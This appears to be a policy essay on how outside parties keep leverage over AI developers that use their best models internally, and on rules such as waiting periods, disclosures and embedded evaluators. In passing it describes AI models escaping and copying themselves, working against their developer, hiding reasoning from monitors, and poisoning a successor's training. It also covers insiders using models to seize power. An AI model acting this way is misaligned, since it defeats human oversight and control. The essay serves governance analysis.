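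Investors who expect a race to superintelligence may want the company to withhold its best model. Suppose that withholding it would cost $10 a share in lost profit, and that winning the race would make each share worth $500 more. An investor who thinks withholding raises the chance of winning by five percentage points would value that increase at $25 a share and favour withholding, while one who thinks it adds only one point would value it at $5 and prefer that the company sell the model.

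The evidence from Mythos Preview suggests that investors can tolerate a delayed release. In April, Nolan (2026) wrote in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that withholding the model could pay off in the long run for Anthropic, then valued at about $380 billion. Seven weeks later, Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion. Its revenue grew extremely fast in those weeks, which probably explains much of the rise, and investors could reasonably expect it to sell a similar model soon. They might react differently to a model that Anthropic planned never to sell.

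Neither cloud partners nor investors are a good substitute for customers who want a safe product. Shareholders can lose only what they paid for their shares, but Anthropic warned in its filing that losses from a catastrophe might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies would suffer more from such a catastrophe than a fund invested only in Anthropic, so it might want strict limits on internal use, but it would need the founders' agreement to get them at Anthropic.

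## Scenarios in which outside pressure disappears

Customers, cloud partners and investors all have some hold over developers today. For one developer to escape them all, five things would have to happen:

1. Its internal models speed up its research.
2. It moves its compute from customers to its own work.
3. Other funding replaces its sales.
4. Its lead grows faster than rivals can catch up.
5. Outsiders can't see this in time to act.

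A developer would withhold a model to speed up its own research. Kwon and Casper note that OpenAI's Sam Altman set a goal of having an automated research "intern" by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. If internal models didn't speed up research, a developer that withheld them would lose sales and gain very little. It could still get ahead of its competitors by buying far more machines, but outsiders would probably notice.

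Compute matters because AI systems that do research have to run experiments. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional account of the next few years, describes a developer that uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 AI researchers and 25% for their experiments. If a developer kept using its compute to serve customers, it would be unable to test the many ideas its AI researchers produced.

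Even with a growing lead, a developer without the funding would have to keep selling something, and customers could still threaten to stop paying. If the funding appeared but the lead did not grow, customers could buy an equally good model from a rival, as long as at least one rival kept selling its best model.

If everything happened except the secrecy, customers would be powerless, but governments could still pass laws or issue orders if they were willing to. METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled has been public since November, but knowing this doesn't by itself slow anything down.

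Treating the five conditions as independent can understate the chance that all of them happen, because faster research also attracts investors, widens the lead and makes it more worthwhile to move compute in-house. To use purely illustrative numbers, if each condition had an independent 60% chance, all five would happen about 8% of the time. If faster research had a 60% chance, and each later condition had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had happened, all five would happen about 25% of the time.

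### How *AI 2027* treats release

The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. At first it acts much like a real developer. In early 2026, several public models match its best product, so it releases Agent-1, which it had been using for research. Later that year it releases a cheaper version, Agent-1-mini.

In January 2027, OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its work on algorithms. The safety team finds that if the model escaped, it might be able to copy itself and survive on other computers. OpenBrain cites this danger as its reason for not releasing Agent-2, but it also wants to focus on research. The only people who know what the model can do are the team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies.

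Agent-3 follows in March and also stays in-house. The safety team puts less effort into preventing misuse, since customers won't have access to the model. Britain's AI safety institute doesn't find out about Agent-3, because OpenBrain's agreement to share models before deployment counted only external deployment.

In July, rivals release models almost as good as the one OpenBrain had in January. They also ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but the president supports OpenBrain. The company responds by releasing Agent-3-mini, which is weaker than Agent-3 but a tenth of the price and far better than anything else on sale.

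Competition still prompts a release but has little effect on OpenBrain's lead. OpenBrain's research multiplier rises from three to ten between January and June. During the six months its rivals spend catching up with Agent-2, OpenBrain makes between 18 months and five years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

The public first hears of the next model, Agent-4, in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo warning that the model may be working against OpenBrain. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up a joint oversight committee with the company. The scenario then has two endings, one in which the company slows down and one in which it races on.

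AI 2027 covers its fictional company's finances only briefly. The company, OpenBrain, earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on compute, so it needs outside capital even before it withholds any models. Anthropic earned about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it has more revenue to lose than OpenBrain, but it has also raised far more money than it needs for the next few quarters.

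### Power inside one company

Stix and colleagues focus more on what a developer does with its lead. They argue that revenue from selling access could come to seem trivial compared with the gains from using a model internally, and that a developer might also stop releasing models to keep rivals from using them.

The paper illustrates the speed with a calculation. Suppose algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, and AI raises this to nine times. A year of progress at the old rate then takes six months, because the square root of nine is three. The paper describes this as tripling the rate of progress, but doing a year's work in half the time is a doubling. Tripling the rate would mean 27-fold gains each year, and the same progress would take four months.

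These gains come from better software, so the developer may not need new data centres. Outsiders would then lose one of their main ways to track AI progress, which is watching companies build data centres and buy chips. The developer could also use its AI workforce to outcompete ordinary companies in almost any industry. Its employees would have little bargaining power because AI systems would do most of the work.

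In the paper's example, an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the next model. They might deliberately start using it for their own ends, or gradually drift into doing so. A government could also give up power without anyone planning it, by coming to depend on the company for intelligence analysis or cyber operations.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that exclusive access to advanced AI could help a small group seize a government. Such a group normally needs help from soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but advanced AI could do much of their work. If only the group could use the best systems for hacking, strategy and weapons development, nobody else would have comparable means of stopping it.

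A developer could have this kind of exclusive access without taking its model off the market. It might sell a version with strong safeguards while a few insiders use one without them. It might also run many more copies than any customer could afford. Selling the model would reduce the difference in capability between insiders and customers, but insiders could still do things that customers couldn't.

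*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, applies the argument to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. It suggests that the model reduces the number of people needed to cause targeted disruption. The post describes Project Glasswing as a useful precedent but criticizes it for letting a few private actors decide who could prepare.

### Secret intelligence explosions

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that they soon surpass people in every important field. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 forum post, asks whether a company could go through one without the public knowing. The author considers this "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

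Besides the fears that Kokotajlo describes, the company might want secrecy to prevent theft or nationalisation. People usually object that too many employees would know. The author replies that AI workers would keep secrets much better than people do, because they can't go home and the company can record everything they write and erase their memories. The company could also move junior researchers to other projects, so that nobody noticed a wave of departures, and leave a very small team directing thousands of AI workers.

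The post discusses funding in more detail than the other scenarios do. Its author guesses that the project could cost anywhere from $70 million to $2 trillion, and mainly uses a range of $10 billion to $100 billion. For comparison, the Channel Tunnel cost about $21 billion in today's money, and OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025. A company could also fund the project by continuing to sell weaker models, or by giving limited access to an industry that pays very well for intellectual work, such as quantitative finance.

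Anthropic's cash after its public offering, roughly $249 billion, is well above that range. But the company's ordinary costs were already about $15.5 billion a quarter, so $100 billion would cover only about a year and a half. Whether a developer could afford this depends on how long the explosion takes and whether customers keep buying the weaker models in the meantime.

The scenarios rely on different parts of the chain:

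| Scenario | Faster research | Compute in-house | Other funding | Growing lead | Outsiders see too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | Yes | Yes | Partly, with older models still on sale | Yes over US rivals, much less over China | The public does, some US officials don't |
| Stix and colleagues | Yes | Implied | Hardly discussed | Yes | Yes |
| *AI-Enabled Coups* (exclusive access) | The likeliest route | Not essential | Not essential | Yes, for a few insiders | Makes a coup easier |
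| *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* | Yes | Yes | Yes, from investors, a government or weaker models | Not essential, since several companies could do it | Yes |

### What the authors have revised

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed several times. In July 2025 the median date for a superhuman coder moved a year and a half later. Kokotajlo then brought his forecast for a similar milestone forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That milestone is the point at which a developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

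In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the speed in the scenario. At 75%, the same milestone would arrive in mid-2027. It also admitted some misses, including the expectation that China would begin merging its AI companies' research in mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened.

The update also lowered the estimated chance of very fast progress after that point. A better algorithm doesn't help until the developer has trained a model with it, and the earlier calculations had left out this training time. Any such delay gives rivals and governments longer to respond.

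Their forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without a government slowing it down. A forecast date therefore isn't a prediction that governments will allow that pace.

Mowshowitz thinks METR's November findings put the world several months ahead of the scenario, which is roughly consistent with the numbers. In *AI 2027*, algorithms supply half of normal progress, so they have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double, as in Cotra's calculation. OpenBrain reaches that point with Agent-2 in January 2027, while METR measured a doubling at Anthropic in October 2026. But METR attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and its measure covers well-specified tasks. The August estimate also combined several measures, and at the time the speed-up from AI was much further behind schedule than most of the others.

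The scenario was a prediction, not a recommendation. In July, the same team proposed a quite different course: delaying superintelligence until 2040, making developers disclose more, and spreading power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### A developer that sells last year's model

This hypothetical case uses invented numbers and is not a forecast. A developer decides to use its best model only for research. It takes in $4 billion a month from selling last year's model to millions of people, spends $5 billion a month, and has $60 billion in cash. It expects 18 months of research to give it a decisive lead, one that no rival could close and that would let it get what it needs without selling models.

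If all its customers left, the developer could keep going for as long as its cash covered its costs. Customers can stop the research by leaving only if

cash ÷ monthly costs < months of research remaining.

After one month, the developer has about $59 billion and 17 months of research left. Without customers, its money would last just under 12 months, so it would have to find new investors or cut back. Customers have a lot of leverage if they act together, but most don't know that a better model exists.

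Over the first year, rivals release better products and the developer's revenue falls steadily to $2 billion a month. It now has $36 billion in cash and six months of research left. Without customers, the cash would last just over seven months, so customers can no longer stop the research by leaving. They still pay $24 billion a year, and the company's accounts make it look dependent on them.

Cloud partners keep their leverage for longer. If one withdrew a quarter of the developer's machines after a year, and research slowed in proportion, the remaining six months of work would take eight months. That delay would matter much more to the developer than losing an ordinary customer.

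| Outsider | After one month | After one year | With a decisive lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Strong if they leave together | Weak | Almost none |
| Cloud partners | Strong, if their contracts let them leave | Strong, for the same reason | Weak, unless the developer still can't replace their machines |
| Investors | Modest, because the cash is already there | Strong if research runs late | Almost none |
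| Rivals | Strong, because customers can switch to them | Modest, because they can take revenue but not stop the research | Almost none |
| Governments | Strong if they know | Strong if they know | Depends on whether they can still enforce an order |

Whether customers keep their leverage depends mostly on how long the research takes. If the developer had needed 30 months instead of 18, it would still have 18 months of research left after the first year. Even with its customers, its money would last only 12 months, so it would need both customers and new investors. Anything that slows the research therefore helps outsiders keep their power.

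### Experiments and real-world data

The most direct reason to expect slower change is that AI researchers have to wait for experiments. *AI 2027* says its forecast already allows for this. In its scenario, OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed in March 2027, yet its progress on algorithms is only four times as fast as it would be without AI. *AI 2027* still forecasts a 50-fold speed-up by September, because by then the models are also better than people at choosing which experiments to run.

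There is little public evidence about whether these bottlenecks will get worse. Mowshowitz reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has so far hit neither a bottleneck nor sharply diminishing returns. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check how far that conclusion extends.

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) makes a different argument, which would leave customers with much more power. He thinks AI systems become good at what they can practise. Programmers left a huge record of their work online, and a computer can often check whether code runs. For most other jobs, the internet contains advice and commentary but very little record of people doing the work, so a model trained on everything written about negotiation may still negotiate badly.

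The missing data may not exist until someone uses the model. A company learns whether a product is good when people decide to buy it, and a data centre can't simulate preferences that nobody has revealed yet. A model that improved itself in isolation would get better at tests but might fail in the real world. Reed concludes that developers will need to deploy their models widely, and that organisations with good data on real work have more leverage than they realise. He also thinks the growing focus on internal deployment may be misplaced.

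*AI 2027* partly addresses the need for training data. In its scenario, OpenBrain pays people billions of dollars to record themselves doing long tasks, generates its own training data, and later uses models to judge work that has no clear right answer. In the August update, Lifland accepts that data could be a bottleneck and guesses that accounting for it would lengthen the forecasts "a bit".

Reed's argument is weaker for AI research and hacking, which developers can practise on their own machines, so a developer could still build up a large lead in both. Running a company or winning an election is harder to practise in private, but the developer in the worked case could learn a lot about these from the millions of people using last year's model. Kwon and Casper point out that an internal system could have full access to detailed data on users' behaviour. Unless customers refused to share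 their data, they might go on supplying what the developer needs without getting its best model in return.

A developer could also enter an industry instead of selling to the companies already in it. Reed thinks this may be the best strategy for OpenAI or Anthropic. It would be slow, expensive and hard to hide, but the developer would then own the data and no longer need those companies as customers.

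### Leaks, staff and the state

Developers are not very good at keeping secrets. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* recounts how a mistake in Anthropic's website software exposed internal documents in spring 2026, including details of an upcoming model. But a leak can still come too late. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the whistleblower goes to the press nine months after OpenBrain starts withholding models. China steals Agent-2 within about a month, long before the public finds out anything.

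The public might also not believe a leak. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that people have heard exaggerated claims about AI for years and could easily dismiss another one. The existence of large data centres wouldn't confirm the leak, because a data centre serving customers looks much the same as one running AI researchers. A commenter on the post suggested that a whistleblower could bring logs or internal correspondence as proof, and the author then became somewhat more optimistic that people would believe a well-prepared whistleblower.

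Employees can refuse to work as well as leak information. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's research would still slow by half if all its human researchers left in June 2027. By September, the researchers can barely follow what the models are doing. Staff who want to influence the company would therefore need to act while it still needs them. They may also want different things from the public. When the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, employees protest and the White House backs down.

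Governments have the most power to stop this chain of events, because their leverage doesn't depend on being customers or suppliers. The US government showed in June 2026 that it could get Anthropic to switch off its best models within days of their release. Pistillo points out that California's SB 53 already requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. According to AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September, so some lawmakers have at least heard the argument.

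*AI 2027* describes how a government could know about the danger and still help the company. In the scenario, the White House learns about Agent-2 almost immediately but is afraid of losing to China. Officials add security requirements and draw up a plan to take other companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, the leading developer, which would raise its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. The plan would also weaken the rivals that customers might otherwise turn to.

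## Rules and inspections that could replace market pressure

When a developer sells its best model, outsiders can use the model, learn what it can do, and gain some bargaining power over the developer. If developers stop selling their best models, laws or inspectors might restore some of these benefits, but most proposals would restore only one. For example, a confidential report to a regulator provides information, but it doesn't let outsiders use the model, and the regulator may have no power to act on the report.

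### A waiting period before research

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law would have five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (the process in which each model helps to build the next), and measures to pace frontier AI in general.

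Under the speed limit, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a model with significantly greater capabilities before using it to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A qualified agency could later make the wait much longer. Amodei wants to stop models from building their successors without human intervention or understanding, which he thinks they may soon be able to do. He doesn't object to routine help from AI, such as writing code that filters training data.

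Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait as an experiment. For the first 14 days after it trains each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, according to the commitment quoted in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) presents the difference between 14 days and 60 as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals.

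Häggström harshly criticizes the 14-day wait. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its models, the waits would total only 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should do far more, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei says the delay helped the company move staff into security work and find and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

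Forecasters expect even the longer wait to have a modest effect. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He estimates that a 14-day wait would delay them by two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that 14-day waits would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both estimates come from AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. The delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

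Even a short delay could restore customers' bargaining power. The developer in the earlier example, which sells last year's model, had six months of research left after a year and enough cash to last just over seven months without customers. If waiting periods added two months, the research would take eight months and the cash would run out first, so customers could again stop the research by leaving together.

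A waiting period may also encourage developers to release a model, because one that can't yet be used for research can still earn money from customers. But Amodei's proposal doesn't require a release, so a developer with plenty of cash could keep the model to itself and wait. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether a developer was obeying the rule. A new model might fix a bug in training code that safety researchers and capabilities researchers both use, and only someone inside the company could see which work it was meant to help.

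### Release before research

Patel likes the waiting period but wants the public to have the model while the developer waits. Under his rule, a developer could not use a model to build its successor until the public had had access to the model for at least 90 days. Eight days earlier, Brinton had proposed a simpler rule that would let developers use only publicly released models for internal research. He thinks this would not hurt developers' revenue much and would still let the US keep its lead over China.

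Suppose a developer finishes training a model on 1 January 2027 and could have it ready for the public on 1 March. The table shows when the developer could start using the model to build a successor.

| Rule | If the public gets the model on 1 March | If the developer never releases it |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 1 January | 1 January |
| Anthropic's 14 days | 15 January | 15 January |
| Amodei's proposal, at 60 days | 2 March | 2 March |
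| Amodei's proposal, at 90 days | 1 April | 1 April |
| Brinton's rule | 1 March | Never |
| Patel's rule | 30 May | Never |

Amodei's waiting period would sometimes let customers catch up anyway. The public got a model as good as Anthropic's Model 4 about six weeks after most Anthropic employees got Model 4. If a 60-day wait had begun when those employees got access, customers would have had a comparable model before Anthropic could use Model 4 to build a successor. A 14-day wait would still have left Anthropic's researchers with a head start of about four weeks.

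Patel and Brinton would go further by making internal-only use pointless for a developer that wants its models to improve AI. Their rules would restore access to the best model, and users would provide information about its faults. Customers would gain less bargaining power, because the developer would have to offer the model but wouldn't need anyone to buy it. Even if every customer left in protest, the developer could continue the research until it ran out of money.

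A developer could also comply in name only, by releasing a model publicly but charging $10,000 per million tokens or limiting each customer to one request a day, so a law would have to set some standard for price and capacity. The rules would reward haste as well, since a developer that cut a month of safety testing could start its research a month earlier. Patel wants developers to take the time they need to build safeguards, but developers would have more reason to do so if the law also required independent testing.

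Patel's rule would matter most when a developer held back a release for safety reasons. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Under the rule, such a pause would also prevent the developer from using the affected models to build their successors.

### Whether a model unsafe for the public is unsafe for research

Patel argues that a developer that doesn't trust a model with the public should not let it build the next one. He considers recursive self-improvement the most dangerous use of AI. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, the company can't rely on them to catch a group of agents poisoning the next model's training data. He thinks the problems a developer must solve before a public release are a subset of those it must solve before self-improvement.

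This argument is persuasive when the danger comes from the model itself. Some employees who opposed further releases in November worried that models were hiding their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Keeping such a model in-house would leave it with access to the code, data and computers it would need to do the most damage.

The argument is less persuasive when the danger comes from users. Without safeguards, a model that always does exactly what it is told would help anyone who wanted to build a biological weapon. If 100 million people could use it and one in a million wanted to do this, it would help 100 people. At the same rate, there is a 0.5% chance that a company with 5,000 employees has even one such person, and screening should lower that further. Because the model is obedient, selling it would be dangerous, but the company could fairly easily trust it with research. Kwon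 and Casper note that companies already use "helpful-only" versions internally because unrestricted models are more useful for research and development.

Patel's rule allows for some of this. He would let Anthropic use Mythos for research as long as the public could use Fable, the version with stronger safeguards. So a developer would only have to make some version of the model safe enough to release, and the risk of misuse would rarely be a good reason to keep the whole model secret.

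A model can also be safe for public use but unsafe for the developer's own research. A customer's chatbot can't change the developer's code, but an internal agent may be able to edit experimental code, launch training runs and direct other AI systems. The agent may have fewer safeguards too. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that often "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

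Users would learn even less about these dangers if the public version refused to do advanced machine-learning research, because they would never see the model do the work that worries Patel most. He thinks such refusals might be sensible, though, because they would stop foreign rivals from using an American model to improve their own while its developer was still waiting. That would remove one of the developer's reasons for secrecy.

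AdamYedidia supports the rule but doubts that 90 uneventful days of public use would be strong evidence that a model is safe for self-improvement. If a model would misbehave only when it had a chance to alter its successor's training, even a billion conversations with customers would not reveal the problem. Bad behaviour in public would be much more informative, since a model that deceives customers should clearly not be training other models.

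### Limits on research compute

Lifland supports waiting periods but also wants to cap the compute that developers use for AI research. He prefers a cap to having the government block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

A cap would help customers more than its supporters usually mention. In the earlier 100-unit example, a developer with very productive research (b = 20) used 80 units for research and 20 to serve customers. If all its customers left, it could move those 20 units to research and lose only 11% of its total value.

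Suppose a law caps research at 50 units. The developer uses the other 50 for customers, and its revenue rises from 44.7 to 70.7. Its total value is 212.1, slightly less than before. If its customers leave, it can't use their compute for research, so it loses all 70.7, a third of its total value. Measured this way, customers have three times as much leverage as before, even though the cap applies only to research.

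The cap would not give customers the best model, because the developer could use its 50 units to serve them an older one. The developer would also have an incentive to describe research as product development or safety work. Enforcing a cap would therefore require inspectors who could check what the machines were doing.

### What the law requires for internal use

Many product rules take effect when a company puts something on the market, so they are a poor fit for a model that never reaches the market. Toh (2026) argues in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must also cover risky uses inside companies. Kwon and Casper examined how far American and European rules covered such uses in January 2026. They found that the rules were vague about which internal uses they covered, were poorly suited to models that change constantly, and left regulators dependent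 on what companies told them.

The main laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A code of practice describes how developers that sign it can comply with the EU law. The table draws on Kwon and Casper's reading of these laws, and on Charnock and colleagues for the EU's incident deadlines.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is internal use covered? | Yes, but the law doesn't define "extensive" use | The same, for models with a link to New York | Probably, if the company puts the model to work in its own operations |
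| Regular information for regulators | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | Confidential risk summaries every quarter | A general description of safety procedures |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Detailed report on each model | Public, but only if outsiders get the model | Public, but only if outsiders get the model | For regulators, but only if the model goes on the market |

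The last row matters most for a developer that keeps its best model in-house. The developer would have to give California a confidential summary of the risks, but it wouldn't have to publish the report that accompanies a released model, so the public would get less information.

The two states also require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. Neither state says whether extensive use depends on the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. A model can go from an experiment to an essential tool without anyone making a decision that counts as deployment.

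Reports can also go out of date quickly. A developer might assess a model in January, then retrain it a little every day, give it new tools and connect it to other models. None of these changes may seem large enough to report, but together they could make the model much more capable by March. Anthropic's best models have been improving by about 29 index points a year, or roughly seven a quarter, which is about the size of the gap between its best internal and public models in early December.

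Regulators can do little to check what they receive, because California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require summaries, not the underlying test results. New York makes large developers register and renew every two years, so officials know which companies to watch but not which models they have. California has no register, but it protects employees who work on serious risks if they report concerns, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to do so. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection.

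A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights, but it could still miss models used only internally. Officials would have to know that a secret model existed before they could ask for it, and the bill's ban on deploying models that break the rules would apply only when a model leaves the company.

Kwon and Casper suggest several penalties, including fines scaled to revenue, a ban on outside sales until a company fixes its internal practices, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. The first two would work less well against a developer that no longer needed customers. A fine of 5% of revenue shrinks by half if revenue halves, and a ban on sales hardly threatens a company that has already stopped selling. Personal liability doesn't depend on sales, so executives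 would still fear it.

### A government power to block internal models

Amodei's outline would give the government a more direct power, to block any release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would also test the models.

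Such a power could replace bargaining power more fully than any disclosure rule, because the government could change a developer's conduct without buying or withholding anything. But officials might block a model for political reasons, or approve a dangerous one for fear of losing to China. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent secret and arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that any process could avoid contested judgements while the science of measuring these risks is so weak, but he would still rather have the government decide than let companies judge their own work.

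Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes two further conditions. Amodei wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and he wants AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the rules. Mowshowitz agrees with both, and with Amodei's view that liability alone isn't enough.

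Liability would give some leverage to people who aren't customers. If an internal model broke into a company's computers, the company might be able to sue the developer even if it had never bought anything from it. But a lawsuit comes after the damage, and a developer can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the developer is worth.

### Disclosures about internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer answer questions about what its internal models can do, how staff use them, which safety measures are in place, and how the company governs them. The developer would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. It would publish a general summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators.

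They single out four questions as useful and fairly easy to answer:

- How do the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models?
- Which safety measures apply to the internal models?
- Which worrying behaviours does the developer watch for, and how would it respond?
- What share of changes to the training process for frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The comparison of capabilities would help customers most. A bank about to sign a three-year contract could ask for an upgrade clause if it knew the developer had a much better model. The figure for human review would be more useful to a regulator. If it fell from 90% to 40% between two reports, the regulator would know that people were losing track of how the next model was being built.

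Disclosure also has risks. If a developer revealed that it was moving compute from customers to research, its rivals might do the same to keep up. Charnock and colleagues would share such figures confidentially. They admit that outsiders can't easily verify a report, but they think developers have weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could be used against them later.

Anthropic's August report suggests that selective wording may be a bigger problem than false statements. Its public statement about how much AI had sped up research was more reassuring than the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* adds that Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so the public statement was defensible. But outsiders learned of the difference only because METR had read both versions.

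### Inspectors inside the companies

Embedded evaluators can check a company's claims against its records, its staff's accounts and the models themselves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers used to get access mostly to finished models that were about to go on sale. They could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier. They also had little chance to examine a company's procedures, for example to check whether its monitoring covered every internal use.

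Anthropic announced in October that METR would get employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team works in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

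Anthropic says it can't publish everything itself, because some information would help criminals or competitors. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, which have less access and narrower rights to publish. It is in early talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI started a more limited scheme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Each has an agreed area of work and can publish its findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

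Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the systems that control them or their successors, including during internal use, and whether anyone reading the models' reasoning would notice. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to check how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating.

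Sam Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found OpenAI's pilot much more restrictive than he had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but reaches the same conclusion. He thinks the pilot may satisfy the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that developers signed with President Trump on 29 September.

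The companies that signed the Accord pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature. An accountant can check a company's accounts against accepted rules, but AI developers don't make standard claims about safety that an auditor could confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She fears that the public will have to rely on private judgements that it can't examine.

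Redactions make outside inspection harder, but METR could at least say publicly that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence from its November assessment. Apollo Research has secured a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. These rights let an evaluator warn readers that something important is missing, even when it can't publish the finding itself.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it had too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges wrote in September, before the new access began, but the staffing problem remains. Six people can't follow the work of about 30,000 research agents without relying heavily on Anthropic's records and on their own AI tools.

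The evaluators' lack of authority is the more serious weakness. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss a government examiner whose report it dislikes. METR's main leverage is that it could publish harsh findings, or leave and explain why. That would hurt a developer that wanted the trust of customers, investors or officials, but one that had stopped caring about their opinion could end the arrangement and lose very little.

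Amodei's proposed law would fix part of this by requiring every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators. If the government could also block a dangerous internal model, it could act on what the evaluators found. Without such rules, customers could still require embedded evaluators in their contracts, for example by reserving the right to leave without penalty if a developer expelled the evaluators. Such a clause would influence a developer only to the extent that it needed customers.

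### Access for researchers and public institutions

Inspectors study a developer's conduct, but outsiders may also want to use its best model for their own work. Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed giving at least 10,000 researchers monitored access to internal models, which would be fairly cheap. If 10,000 researchers each used $1,000 worth of the model a month, the total would be $10 million, or about 0.3% of the roughly $3.3 billion a month that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

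Giving 10,000 researchers access to the model would restore much of the information that a release provides, especially if they could publish without permission. They would have little bargaining power, because the developer wouldn't depend on them for money. They could also use the model to build defences, such as better tools for detecting cyberattacks. But such wide access would create more opportunities for theft and misuse, so the developer would have to screen and monitor the researchers. It could be tempted to choose people unlikely to criticise it.

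In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose sharing advanced capabilities among several independent institutions, so that no small group has them to itself. If a government agency used an internal model to write software for the army, for instance, a legislature's own experts could use the same model to look for hidden backdoors. A court or an audit office might need the model to understand evidence that another model had produced. Unlike most researchers, these institutions would already have legal powers to act on what they found.

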